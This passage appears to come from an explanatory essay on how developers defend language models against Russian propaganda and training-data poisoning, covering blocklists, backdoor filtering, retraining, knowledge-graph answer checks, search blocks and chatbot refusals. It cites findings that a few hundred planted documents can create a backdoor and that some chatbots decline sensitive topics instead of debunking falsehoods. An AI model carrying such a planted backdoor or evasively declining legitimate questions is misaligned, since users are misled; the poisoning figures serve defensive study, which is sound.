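Developers can remove known propaganda sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered propaganda in this way. But the same claims can arrive from sites that are not on the blocklist. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* raises the concern that Pravda links on Wikipedia could affect models trained on it. Filters against backdoors also have to be extremely thorough. If someone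 planted 100,000 documents and a filter caught 99.5 percent of them, 500 would remain, twice the number that was enough to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that switched languages, but by different amounts in different runs. A developer also has to suspect a problem before trying this, and ordinary benchmarks may not reveal one.

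Another defence is to check the model's answers. Alber and colleagues compared models' medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of verified relations such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone reports that the method caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content in a simulation. The method is a small example of the neurosymbolic design that Marcus recommends. But if 1 percent of answers were harmful and the check also flagged 5 percent of the sound ones, about five in six flags would be false alarms. The graph also has to contain the relevant fact, which is unlikely for claims about very recent events.

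Search tools can block bad sources immediately. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. The block also seems to have been incomplete, since Copilot produced most of the Pravda citations in the academics' test that April.

A chatbot can also decline to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots gave false information in NewsGuard's tests twice as often as a year earlier, after developers had given them web access and made them decline less often. But declining leaves the falsehood unchallenged. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots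 often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive.

Publishing more reliable text is the remedy that best fits the data-void explanation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors where dubious sources are plentiful and good ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers. But several of the claims for which chatbots cited Pravda sites were so obscure that no one had publicly debunked them, so there were no such articles to include.
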